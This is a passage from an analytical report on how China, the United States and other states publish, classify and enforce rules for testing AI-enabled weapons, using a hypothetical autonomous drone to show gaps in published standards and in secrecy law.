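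4. In flight, the model labels a vehicle as a launcher and proposes an attack. The monitor finds that the vehicle is 300 metres from a hospital, blocks the attack and switches to a safe fallback, such as climbing and circling.
5. The drone asks the operator to take over. Testers measure the time from this request to the operator's first stable and effective command.
6. Before fielding, testers deliberately introduce faults, such as a false position or a broken sensor, and confirm that the monitor still intervenes.
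7. In service, the unit records how often the drone breaks its limits and investigates if the rate rises.

The distances and the confidence limit are invented, because the standard leaves such figures to the user. It also sets no maximum for the takeover time. If an operator needs 7.5 seconds to take control of a drone flying at 30 metres per second, the drone covers 225 metres in that time. That delay may be harmless for a drone circling at height but far too long for one already diving.

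The functional safety standard still goes further than China's diplomatic statements, which don't specify how quickly a human must be able to stop a weapon. The standard provides a way to measure the delay, and a PLA directive could add a limit.

The monitor can check the drone's position against a map, but it cannot easily detect that the model has mistaken an ambulance for a launcher, because recognising vehicles was too complex for a simple program. If the ambulance is far from any hospital and the model's confidence is high, the attack satisfies every limit and goes ahead.

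The confidence limit therefore protects civilians only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right. The standard measures this with expected calibration error. Suppose the model labels 100 vehicles with 90 per cent confidence and gets 70 right, and labels another 100 with 60 per cent confidence and gets 55 right. The gaps are 20 and 5 percentage points, so the average error is 12.5 points. A model this overconfident would often pass the limit when it should not. The reliability standard requires developers to correct such errors and to decide in advance what happens when confidence is low.

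### Do the standards set a bar that a system could fail?

The standards mostly do not set required values. The functional safety standard defines dozens of measures and gives formulas for many of them but, like the 22 model practices, leaves someone else to choose the required values. A supplier could calculate every measure, report poor results and still have followed the formulas correctly.

The verification standard is much more precise about the test equipment than about the result. In field trials, the tracking equipment must locate the vehicles to within centimetres, and testers may lose no more than 1 per cent of the data. The trials must cover at least three combinations of weather and light, with communication delays of 50 milliseconds to 2 seconds. But the standard sets no minimum share of targets that the system must recognise.

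The verification standard's measures would also miss the main fault in the example drone. The standard defines target recognition as the number of targets identified correctly, divided by the number present. The drone's model scores 95 per cent if testers count only launchers as targets, and its false alarms do not affect the score. A buyer who used this standard alone might never learn that only about 49 per cent of the drone's alarms would be correct. The functional safety standard does include this measure, which is called precision.

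The threat assessment score has a similar gap. It counts only judgments about enemy targets, so a system could score 100 per cent in a trial that included no civilians. Lawyers conducting a weapons review would need to know how the system behaves when civilians are present.

The testability standard does set thresholds, but they apply to how easily a system can be tested, for example whether engineers can inspect its internal state and repeat a result. Assessors score nine such qualities, combine the scores into an index between 0 and 1, and award a grade. An index of at least 0.9 earns an A, and anything below 0.6 earns an E. The grade doesn't measure how well the system works, so a drone with an A could still fail all its tests.

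The grade also depends on weights that experts choose for each system. Suppose a drone scores 0.9 on eight of the qualities but only 0.5 on test coverage, the share of possible situations its tests include. With equal weights its index is about 0.86, a B. If the experts give coverage 60 per cent of the weight, the index falls to 0.66, a D. There may be good reasons to vary the weights, but a supplier with influence over them could change its system's grade.

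The requirements are firmer on updates. The functional safety standard requires engineers to analyse the effects of every software or model update and repeat a full set of tests to confirm that the existing safety functions still work, whereas the model practices left the depth of retesting open. If the drone's developers reuse the same images each time, they may gradually adjust the model to those images, raising its score without improving its performance in the field. The reliability standard guards against this by forbidding developers to use test data for training or tuning. Following both standards would require a steady supply of new test images.

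The standards also show signs of hasty drafting. In the verification standard's table for recording target recognition, testers are instructed to enter the total number of targets present as the number correctly identified, and the number of completed missions as the total number of targets. These look like copying mistakes, but a tester who followed them would get a meaningless score. In the testability standard, the formula for the probability of contaminating test data counts the times contamination was avoided, so avoiding it every time would give a contamination probability of 100 per cent.

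Careful engineers would notice and correct such mistakes, but the mistakes suggest that nobody had used these two standards in a real acceptance test before the institute published them, or at least that nobody had reported the problems. The standards are good evidence that people in China's arms industry know what testing AI involves, but much weaker evidence that the PLA tests its AI this way.

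### What remains unpublished, and what a search can show

Four sets of CMC regulations, on procurement, testing, contract supervision and equipment research, are relevant to military AI but have no known public text. The public record also contains no GJB written for AI, no error limits that the PLA applies to its AI systems, and no results from its tests. Outsiders do not know whether the limits or the AI-specific GJBs exist.

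The sources above give the titles of about twenty GJBs, none of which mentions AI, algorithms or unmanned systems. These are a tiny part of the catalogue. The 2023 contract terms standard is number 11057, so the numbering had passed 11,000 by then, although some of those standards are no longer in force. If 50 of 11,000 GJBs were on AI, a random selection of twenty would include at least one of them only about 9 per cent of the time. The actual selection is not random either, because it comes mostly from documents on quality and terminology, which have less reason to cite a standard on AI.

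Searching by title is also difficult. *Normalized Naming of Military Standards* (Hu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains the rules for naming GJBs, which changed in 2025. Hu, Yuan and colleagues work at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. A GJB title normally ends with a fixed phrase for its type, such as "test method", "evaluation method" or "general requirements". Four of the five group standards have "technical requirements" in their titles, which is not one of the recommended endings. A military version of the functional safety standard would probably have a different name, so a search for the civilian title might miss it.

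The defence industry also has its own series of standards, labelled GF, with separate naming rules. A search limited to GJBs would miss these and the internal standards of arms companies and PLA units.

Hu and colleagues give only parts of several titles, replacing the rest with dots. They also describe a standard for evaluating software they call only "A" during performance trials and after later upgrades. Retesting after upgrades is one of the main things an AI test standard has to cover, but Hu and colleagues do not say whether "A" uses AI or which body issued the standard.

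## Is China less open than other military powers?

Every military keeps some of its weapons rules secret, so the PLA's silence on AI is significant only if other militaries publish more. The United States publishes more than the United Kingdom, Russia, Israel or India about how it approves weapons that use AI. But it began rewriting its approval rules in 2026, and it does not disclose which weapons it has approved under them.

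### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It binds the whole department, which cleared it for public release.

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can call off. A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the individual target or a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks.

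The armed drone from the earlier example is autonomous because its operator does not choose which launchers to attack. China's proposed ban would not cover it, and the United States would not ban it either. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. But senior US officials would have to approve the drone twice.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
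|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that they can, with the actual controls and training |
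| Limits | The drone stays within a set time and area, or else breaks off or asks the operator | The unit has a way to notice changes in environment, data or use that could cause failures |
| Testing | Test plans are ready | Tests have covered realistic conditions and enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the full review |

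Engineers must also test later changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. The drone would need a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures became substantially different, and the directive does not define "substantially".

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones by shooting at incoming equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

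Unarmed platforms fall outside the directive. A drone that only labels launchers for a missile battery would not need approval under it, nor would software that recommends targets to a commander. China's 2022 working paper left the status of these systems unclear. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which could bring drones and software like these under the rules.

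The directive also gives no error rates. It requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence" in the weapon and the risk of unintended attacks to fall to "acceptable levels". An under secretary oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive does not list any. A supplier could not tell from it whether the example drone, half of whose alarms are false, would pass.

### Ethical principles, testing guidance and annual reports

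In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, requiring it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" means that the Pentagon defines each system's uses and tests it for them throughout its life. "Governable" means that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These principles are about as general as China's calls for human control, but the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires the officials who approve a weapon to check that it will comply with them. No known Chinese rule requires a PLA officer to check anything against China's principles.

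The directive also requires the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to issue guidance on testing AI in weapons, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who runs the independent test office, to oversee standards for realistic trials. In December 2024 the Pentagon published a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

The Pentagon's test office reports to Congress every year. The public edition summarises the trials of major programmes one by one, while the Pentagon restricts a fuller edition. Readers of the public edition can learn that a programme has performed poorly or has not been tested enough, though often without the figures. The PLA is not known to publish anything similar.

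### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff. The office kept its legal duties, but it can now observe fewer trials, and its reports may become less informative.

The United States has also pulled back from earlier policies on responsible AI. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI in 2025, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025). In January 2026, Hegseth issued a strategy to speed up military AI. It calls for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" and for using AI agents in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. On 9 January,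 Hegseth also told the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

This led to a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon the previous July, according to CBS News. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said today's most advanced models were "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 27 February and made a deal with OpenAI the same day. The Anthropic contract has since been cancelled.

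By 1 May eight companies had agreed to provide AI for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). The Pentagon is not publicly known to have put any of the most advanced commercial models inside an autonomous weapon. If it did, Directive 3000.09 would still apply. But allowing "any lawful use" removes a safeguard that some suppliers had added themselves, and the law of armed conflict specifies no error rate that could replace it.

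Trump then ordered a rewrite of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave Hegseth 90 days to update it and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum also rescinded Biden's national security memorandum on AI and its accompanying guidance. It still calls for rigorous testing but does not mention the five ethical principles, which remain part of the 2023 directive. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) was still discussing in late July what the new definitions should be. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

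Two other provisions could make American policy less open. The memorandum ordered a classified annex within 90 days, so outsiders know that the government ordered the annex but not what it requires. They are in much the same position with the PLA's 2022 testing regulations. The memorandum also told defence and intelligence leaders to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, "at appropriate classification levels", for review before publication "where appropriate".

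The Pentagon may also have changed a rule on human control with little publicity. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, reports that in April the Pentagon "quietly approved" changes to its targeting doctrine. The changes cover "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A post on a software company's blog is weak evidence for such an important claim, but if the report is right, the public learned of the change only after officials had approved it.

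Most of the other changes were public. Hegseth and Trump announced that they wanted fewer restrictions and faster deployment, so the United States became less cautious without becoming much less open.

### Britain, India, Russia and Israel

The United Kingdom has published both principles and a binding rule. Its directive on AI in defence, Joint Service Publication 936, dates from November 2024 and requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education. A wider policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, promises "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context. Both phrases leave room for interpretation, as China's do, but outsiders can compare them and ask which applies.

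India published a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in 2024, and Mishra and colleagues find that its principles resemble those of the United States and Britain. They conclude that China has not yet formalised such principles and has instead affirmed more general aims at the UN.

Some democracies have not published clear rules for testing military AI either. France set up a defence AI agency in 2024 and plans to invest €2 billion in military AI by 2030. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) warns that France could rely too heavily on AI advice, especially where standards for testing and oversight are unclear.

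Russia has been blunt about its position. At UN talks in May 2023, a Russian diplomat noted that many delegations cared most about human control and said that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different", as Hiebert recounts. Because of the war in Ukraine, more is known about how Russia uses military AI than about its rules for using it. Grantland and colleagues describe Glaz, software that extracts coordinates from drone video, and Groza, which calculates firing data.

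Israel also has no known public directive on AI weapons, although its targeting systems Lavender and Gospel became well known during the fighting in Gaza. Israel, China, Russia and the United States all declined to sign the 2026 summit declaration on military AI.

The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and Grantland and colleagues note that China's AI weapons have never been used in combat. Journalists and enemies have uncovered many details about Russian and Israeli systems, some from captured equipment, that neither government chose to publish. Outsiders have no such evidence about PLA systems, so China would look more secretive than Russia or Israel even if all three had the same publication policy.

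| State | Principles | Binding AI directive | AI test standard | Weapons-review procedure | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Published, mainly for other states | None known | No PLA standard known; voluntary group standards published | Not published | General testing rules exist; whether an AI rule exists is unknown |
| United States | Published | Published; rewrite ordered in 2026 | Manual published in 2024; new methods may be partly classified | Requirements published | Content of the main rules, little about compliance |
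| United Kingdom | Published | Published | No separate standard known | Description published | Content of the main rules, little about compliance |
| India | Published | None known | Evaluation framework published | None known | Some content, little about compliance |
| Russia | Positions stated at the UN | None known | None known | None known | Little about rules, some practice visible in war |
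| Israel | Unclear | None known | None known | None known | Little about rules, some practice visible in war |

"None known" is a weaker finding for India, Russia and Israel than for China, because there is less research on their internal rules. Any of the three may have published a document in its own language that foreign analysts missed.

### Who publishes weapons-review procedures?

China has a clearer treaty duty to review new weapons than the United States does. It joined Additional Protocol I, whose Article 36 requires such reviews, in 1983. Britain and Russia are also parties, but the United States, India and Israel are not.

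Even so, the United States has published more than China about its legal reviews. Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before development and a completed one before fielding, and names the other Pentagon rules that lawyers must follow. Britain's defence ministry published a description of its own review process in 2016.

China does not publish detailed weapons review procedures comparable to those of "many Western states", according to *Compliance by Design III* (2026), a Lieber Institute analysis by Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum. China's National Defense Law commits the country in general terms to observing its treaties. Mako adds that Chinese military standards and directives refer to the law of armed conflict, but he does not name any. It remains unknown which office conducts the reviews, at what stage, and whether it can stop a weapon.

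Mako goes further, arguing that China subordinates legal safeguards to rapid modernization. Part of the evidence is that public documents on Chinese armed drones show little sign of features such as automated abort functions. That absence is good evidence that manufacturers do not publish such details, but weaker evidence that the drones lack the features. The late-2025 group standards, though voluntary, call for safety monitors and emergency stops.

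Even when the review procedure is public, governments rarely release the legal assessment of a particular weapon, because it may describe how the weapon works and where it fails. Directive 3000.09 requires lawyers to assess the example drone twice, but the public would probably never see what they concluded about ambulances.

### A published rule with secret results

Directive 3000.09 is a well-documented case of a published rule that is applied in secret. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. That could mean the United States had built no weapon that needed the review, or that the definitions and exemptions were so generous that nothing qualified.

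After the 2023 update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon stopped saying whether officials had approved any autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that journalists asked repeatedly over several months. A spokesperson replied that the department could not comment on the review of "any particular weapon system". One senior Pentagon expert said that the review process had started but indicated that the details were classified. Officials did not explain why they would not comment.

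The Pentagon thus became more secretive about its reviews just after publishing a more detailed rule for them. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still called the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. The public does not know how many weapons officials have approved, whether they have ever rejected one, or what error rates they accepted.

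*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who describes a "double black box": the government keeps its decisions secret, and the AI systems behind them are also hard to understand.

The United States also keeps some of its rules on lethal force secret, at least for a time. In 2016 the government released an 18-page policy on approving drone strikes outside war zones, which Roll Call's *U.S. Releases Redacted Drone Strike ‘Playbook’* (2016) calls "once-secret". A 230-page manual on choosing and checking targets became public the same year, according to Aftergood's *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (2016). Before then, someone who searched only public documents could have wrongly concluded that the United States had no detailed rules on these subjects, and the same mistake is possible with the PLA.

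Publishing the 2023 directive has still made a difference, because people outside the Pentagon can dispute specific parts of it and identify in public what a rewrite might remove. A week after Trump ordered the rewrite, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth, listing protections in the existing text, such as geographic limits and the ability to terminate an attack, and asking how the new version would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians.

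Congress also receives information that the public may not. The defense secretary must notify its defense committees within 30 days of a change to the directive, and report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires notice of waivers and adds legal reviews to the annual report. These requirements don't make the reviews public, but they let some people outside the Pentagon check whether it follows its own rule.

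### Where China stands out

China's biggest difference from the United States and Britain is that those two countries have each published a binding AI rule, while nobody outside China can confirm that the PLA has one. India has also published more than China about how its forces should evaluate AI. China is not clearly less open than Russia or Israel, neither of which is known to have published a directive.

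China is less open than the United States about the content of its rules, but the difference is one of degree. The CMC announces regulations but withholds their text. The Pentagon publishes its main directive, but withholds some related rules and may classify more of its testing methods. None of the published documents sets an error limit for a particular weapon. The Chinese group standards define more ways of measuring an AI model's errors than Directive 3000.09 does, but only the directive is binding.

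All six militaries are secretive about compliance, and each has the same reason to hide where its targeting models fail. The United States is a partial exception because its test office publishes reports and Congress receives notices. But outsiders usually cannot learn whether a particular American autonomous weapon passed its tests, any more than they can for a Chinese one.

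## Do secrecy and the lack of outside oversight explain the silence?

The simplest explanation for the missing guidelines is that nobody with power over the PLA asks for them. Chinese officials treat most information about weapons as secret, so an officer who writes a testing rule would need a reason to release it. The PLA answers to the Communist Party, not to a legislature, a court or the press, so nobody outside the chain of command can force it to publish. Suppliers need to know the rule, but the PLA can give them a copy privately.

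Chinese law and practice support each of these steps. Together, the steps explain the lack of a public test standard well, but they explain the lack of general principles much less well, because an enemy would learn almost nothing from such principles.

### What the law makes secret

The main legal basis for this secrecy is the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), whose latest revision took effect on 1 May 2024. It covers matters whose disclosure could harm national security, including secrets about "the building of national defense and activities of the armed forces". The CMC decides which military matters are secret, and it would also issue any binding rule on AI weapons, so it would decide whether outsiders may read that rule.

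The CMC does not have to show the public its list of secrets either. Under the full Chinese text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024), officials need to disclose such lists only to the people concerned, so outsiders cannot check whether AI test standards are on the list.

The law does not make every military document secret, and it bars officials from marking non-secret material as secret. In 2025, China's state secrecy bureau told offices to classify as little and as precisely as possible. But an officer who is unsure has good reasons to classify. An office that thinks a document needs a higher authority's decision must protect it before asking. The law punishes people who mishandle a secret, for example by sending it through the ordinary post, even if the consequences are not serious. It punishes officials for wrongly classifying a document,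 or wrongly leaving one unclassified, only if serious consequences follow. Such consequences are far more likely from leaving a targeting model's weaknesses unclassified than from classifying a checklist unnecessarily.

Secrecy also spreads because work that carries out a classified task generally takes the same classification. Suppose the performance requirements for the armed drone in the earlier examples are secret. An engineer who turned them into a test plan would probably have to classify the plan at the same level, even if most of it was ordinary advice about lighting and sample sizes. Classification at the lowest of the three levels normally lasts up to ten years, so a plan from 2023 could stay closed until 2033, or longer if officials extend the period.

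Even an unclassified guideline may stay inside the office that wrote it. Article 64 requires offices to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would have some adverse effect if released. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* identifies the article as new. The CMC writes the PLA's own detailed secrecy rules, which could be stricter.

### Who could make the PLA publish a rule?

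China's cabinet, the State Council, must publish its regulations promptly in its gazette, on a government website and in national newspapers, according to China Daily's English version of the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). The cabinet must normally release a draft for comment as well. The State Council (2024) also forbids officials to classify anything that the law requires them to make public.

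The CMC makes military regulations under a separate power, which Global Military Justice Reform's *New Chinese regulation on military legislation* (2017) traces to the 2015 version of the Legislation Law. Military regulations have the same rank as the cabinet's, but the CMC does not have to publish them in the gazette. Regulations that the CMC and the cabinet issue together are made public. For example, the government published the full text of the 2024 regulations on the placement of veterans, which Xi signed as CMC chairman alongside the premier.

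The legislature has little leverage over the CMC. Under the National Defense Law, as translated by China Justice Observer, the commission commands the armed forces, decides their strategy and enacts their regulations. Lowsen (2021), writing about the law's latest revision, stresses that the PLA takes its orders from the party, not the state. The legislature checks some kinds of regulations against the constitution through a filing system, described in China Justice Observer's *China Enhances Review and Filing System for Laws and Regulations* (2024). It is unclear whether the CMC's regulations go through this system, and filing them would not make them public. No Chinese court is known to have ordered the PLA to release a rule.

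Journalists and bloggers cannot easily provide the missing outside oversight. In February 2025 ten civilian and military bodies issued measures on military information online, which Hope (2025) analyses in *Military Content Restrictions Could Indicate Trouble Ahead*. The measures ban posts that promote "nationalization of the army", the idea that the armed forces should belong to the state and not the party. They also ban posting military secrets and other unpublished information, so a blogger who obtained an unclassified PLA guideline on AI could break the rules just by posting it.

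Other countries mostly fit this explanation. The United States, Britain and India have elected legislatures and a press that can put pressure on the armed forces, and all three have published more about military AI than China has. Russia, where such pressure is weak, has no known public directive. Israel has none either, despite its elected legislature, independent courts and critical press, so outside oversight does not guarantee publication. Six countries are too few to support a firm conclusion.

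The PLA needs cooperation from only one outside group, its suppliers, and the secrecy law already covers them. A company doing classified weapons research or production must obtain a secrecy qualification, and the office that hires it must sign a secrecy agreement with it. Review rules issued in 2017 for early-stage weapons research took the same approach to research proposals. Only applicants for classified topics needed the right qualification, but all applicants had to submit their applications in person. The PLA could distribute an AI test standard to qualified firms in much the same way. This would inconvenience a start-up that wanted to know the requirements before paying for the qualification, but start-ups couldn't force the PLA to publish them.

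### Regulations without a text

The PLA often announces that a regulation exists without releasing it. The 2022 regulations on equipment testing are one case among several.

| Subject of the rule | In force from | What the public received |
|---|---|---|
| Military metrology (measurement and calibration) | January 2021 | Summary of 44 articles |
| Military equipment in general | January 2021 | Summary of 100 articles |
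| Equipment procurement | November 2021 | Summary of 42 articles |
| Equipment testing | February 2022 | Summary of 56 articles |
| Supervision of procurement contracts | March 2022 | Summary |
| Equipment research | March 2025 | Summary of 49 articles |
| Military theory work | March 2026 | Summary |
| Drafting of military legislation | 2017 | Full text |
| Daily life and conduct in the PLA | May 2018 | Full text |
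| Placement of veterans | September 2024 | Full text |
| Military information online | March 2025 | Full text |

The summaries give very little detail. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment procurement* (2021) and *Xi signs order to release revised military metrology regulations* (2020) are each three sentences long. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to release revised regulations on military equipment* (2021) says slightly more, explaining how the CMC, the regional commands and the services divide their responsibilities, but it is still a brief account of 100 articles. Grevatt (2022) gives the date and purpose of the contract provisions but little else. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military theory work* (2026) continues the practice, mentioning procedures for evaluating and sharing research without setting them out.

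The military rules that became public differ from an AI test standard in subject or readership. Global Military Justice Reform's *Quick look at China's new regulations on military legislation (Part 1)* (2017) reports that the CMC released the full rules on drafting legislation a few weeks after a brief notice without the text. The 2018 Internal Affairs Regulations, available on a kung fu school's website, cover oaths, uniforms, leave and mobile phones. Neither set of rules would help an enemy defeat a weapon. The rules on veterans and online information have to be public because people outside the armed forces must follow them. An AI test standard would be sensitive, and its readers would be officers and qualified suppliers, so the PLA would have reason to withhold it, like the equipment regulations.

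The PLA is not known to have published any of the six rules on equipment and metrology. A standard estimate for small samples adds one to the number published and two to the total, which puts the publication rate for such rules at roughly one in eight. At that rate, as the earlier calculation showed, the lack of a published text is only weak evidence that no AI testing rule exists.

The lack of an announcement may be more informative than the lack of a published text. State media announced all seven of the regulations that the public knows only from summaries, and intelligentization is one of the PLA's official goals, so separate CMC regulations on AI weapons would have been an obvious thing to announce too. No such announcement is known. This is modest evidence that no AI regulation exists at the highest level, though a list of announced regulations cannot show how many the CMC never announces.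 It is much weaker evidence against the existence of a national military standard or a department's internal rule, since the national press would not normally report either.

### A shrinking public record

Outsiders who cannot read a rule can still look for traces of it in tenders, journals and official statements, but these have become harder to find. In 2010, China Brief's *China’s Emerging Debate on Military Transparency* described signs that Beijing was reconsidering its old view that transparency helps the strong at the expense of the weak. The PLA was growing stronger, so it had more to gain from showing what it could do. But Hope recalls that by 2019 the same journal reported that information on the PLA was much harder to get than ten years earlier.

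China published its last general white paper on defence in 2019, before the PLA adopted intelligentization as an official goal in 2020. In 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, suspended foreign subscribers' access to some of its collections, including dissertations and conference papers. Engineers and officers have discussed weak testing standards in Chinese journals, so limits on access to academic work could hide useful evidence.

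The biggest loss may be the PLA's procurement notices. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal that the PLA had published in 2023 and 2024. The paper does not cite individual notices because they are sensitive and "no longer accessible online", but it invites readers with questions to contact the authors. Outsiders can no longer simply search the originals for the number of an AI test standard. Finding one would have been some of the best evidence that such a standard exists.

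The PLA published these notices to attract companies that had not worked with it before. Some were surprisingly open about sensitive needs in space and cyber operations, though the collection contained no requests for major weapons. The PLA is evidently willing to disclose a good deal when it wants something from outsiders, but it gains much less from publishing a safety rule.

Official warnings about leaks have also increased. In December 2024 the Ministry of State Security wrote that foreign intelligence agencies were exploiting open sources and that some Chinese offices had released information without a proper secrecy check. The measures on online military information followed two months later. Jiang (2025) reports in *Rules on dissemination of military info unveiled* that they have 30 articles and cover military-themed websites and individual posts.

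These restrictions make existing rules harder to detect, but they are too recent to fully explain the silence. The PLA had not published an AI safety guideline even when its tenders were still online.

### What do civilian AI rules show?

The Chinese state publishes a lot about the safety of AI used by civilians. Government offices are the most useful comparison with the military because they also belong to the state and handle secrets. In October 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and another central agency published *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), a guide to using large models in government work.

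Suppose a county office wants a chatbot to answer questions about building permits. It should, in principle, use a model that a higher level of government already provides. Before launch, officials should test the model's algorithms, output and connected data, check it for security weaknesses, and fix any problems. After launch, they should warn users about the chatbot's limits, check its answers, audit its logs and report safety incidents. They must also keep state secrets and work secrets out of unclassified models.

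The guide is a "basic reference" and sets no error limits, such as how many wrong answers about permits an office should tolerate. But it does assign responsibilities and require testing before launch, which no published PLA document is known to do specifically for AI.

Technical standards are a second point of comparison. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) set a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards on AI by 2026. The planned system has one branch for testing and evaluation and another for safety and governance. A draft was public before the final version, so outsiders could see how the plan changed.

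China also has public rules for companies on labelling AI-generated content, which Han Kun Law Offices list among the new regulations of March 2025. The PLA's procurement notices included requests for tools to generate deepfakes, but if it has rules for its own use of synthetic content, outsiders don't know what they are.

None of this amounts to a written exemption for the military. The guide to large models does not mention the PLA. It addresses government departments, and the agencies that issued it command no military units. The standards plan names ten fields of application, including farming, finance, healthcare and transport, but not defence. The secrecy law is a more direct example of how China separates military rules from civilian ones, because it applies to the armed forces but leaves the CMC to write the details for them. A civilian regulator that wanted to set testing rules for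 the PLA's AI would probably need the CMC's agreement.

China's published safety rules for civilian AI show that its officials do not object to publishing such rules in general or think AI is too new for testing requirements. They also show that Chinese institutions have enough expertise to write at least general requirements. But they do not show that secrecy explains the PLA's silence, because military AI differs from civilian AI in other ways too. For example, it is harder to test because an enemy will try to make it fail. The PLA also might not have finished writing a standard.

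Publishing the civilian rules is also practical, because thousands of offices and companies have to follow them and a public website is the cheapest way to reach them all. The PLA can reach its units through its own channels.

### Why not publish general principles?

Secrecy is a poor explanation for the lack of published AI principles for the PLA itself. A test standard for an armed drone might reveal that its model struggles in fog or against a certain kind of netting, but a principle that commanders remain responsible for AI-assisted attacks would not expose such weaknesses. The Pentagon published five such principles in 2020 without revealing how any weapon works, and China has recommended similar ones to other governments since 2021.

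Classifying safety guidelines would also be hard to justify. State secrets are supposed to be matters whose disclosure could harm national security, and the secrecy bureau wants offices to classify as little as possible. The law also lets offices mark specific points in a document as secret, so if a guideline mixes harmless principles with sensitive test methods, the PLA could in theory release the principles and withhold the rest.

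A defender of the secrecy explanation could reply that the PLA can keep a document private without classifying it. If nobody demands the principles, an officer gains nothing by releasing them and takes a small risk. Foreign governments could also hold the PLA to published principles. If the PLA promised that operators would always be able to stop an autonomous weapon, analysts would ask whether each new drone could keep attacking after losing its data link. China can recommend the same principle to the world with less risk of embarrassment, because nobody can point to a PLA order that a particular drone violates.

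This reply explains why the PLA might prefer to say nothing, but the reason is now to avoid commitments rather than to protect secrets. It also overlooks a diplomatic benefit of publishing. China's diplomats have spent years calling for human control of weapons, and a single page of principles that bound the PLA would make those calls more convincing. The PLA released its regulations on daily life and on drafting legislation without any known pressure from a legislature or court, so a lack of outside demand does not always keep its rules private.

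Secrecy probably explains why outsiders cannot read a PLA test standard for AI, if one exists. Publishing principles would do China little harm and could help it abroad, so their absence needs a further explanation. The PLA's leaders may not have agreed on any, or they may not want to limit what its forces can do with AI.

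## Does the political system reward fast deployment over safety?

One reason the PLA's leaders might not want to limit AI is that they want it in service soon. On this explanation, China's political system rewards officers who deliver new technology on schedule and rarely holds them responsible if it fails years later, so few have a reason to spend extra months on testing. The argument has three premises:

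1. Leaders set modernization goals with dates, chiefly 2027 and 2035.
2. An officer's career depends on progress that superiors can see before those dates.
3. The cost of skipping a test comes later, or falls on someone else.

If all three are true, officers will test AI less than would be good for the PLA. That is a reason to doubt the PLA's safety practice, but it does not by itself explain why the PLA has published no guideline.

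### Kania's warning in 2020

The worry that China might deploy military AI before it is safe predates most of the PLA's known AI purchases. Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, a Brookings Institution paper, warned that the Chinese military "could rush to deploy" weapons that were unsafe, untested or unreliable in real operations. Her main reason was that PLA leaders relied so heavily on innovation to catch up with and overtake the US military. She quoted Xi as saying that in fierce military competition "only the innovators win". She also thought that the PLA's lack of recent combat experience might lead it to expect too much of new technology, and that training and simulation could only partly make up for that lack of experience.

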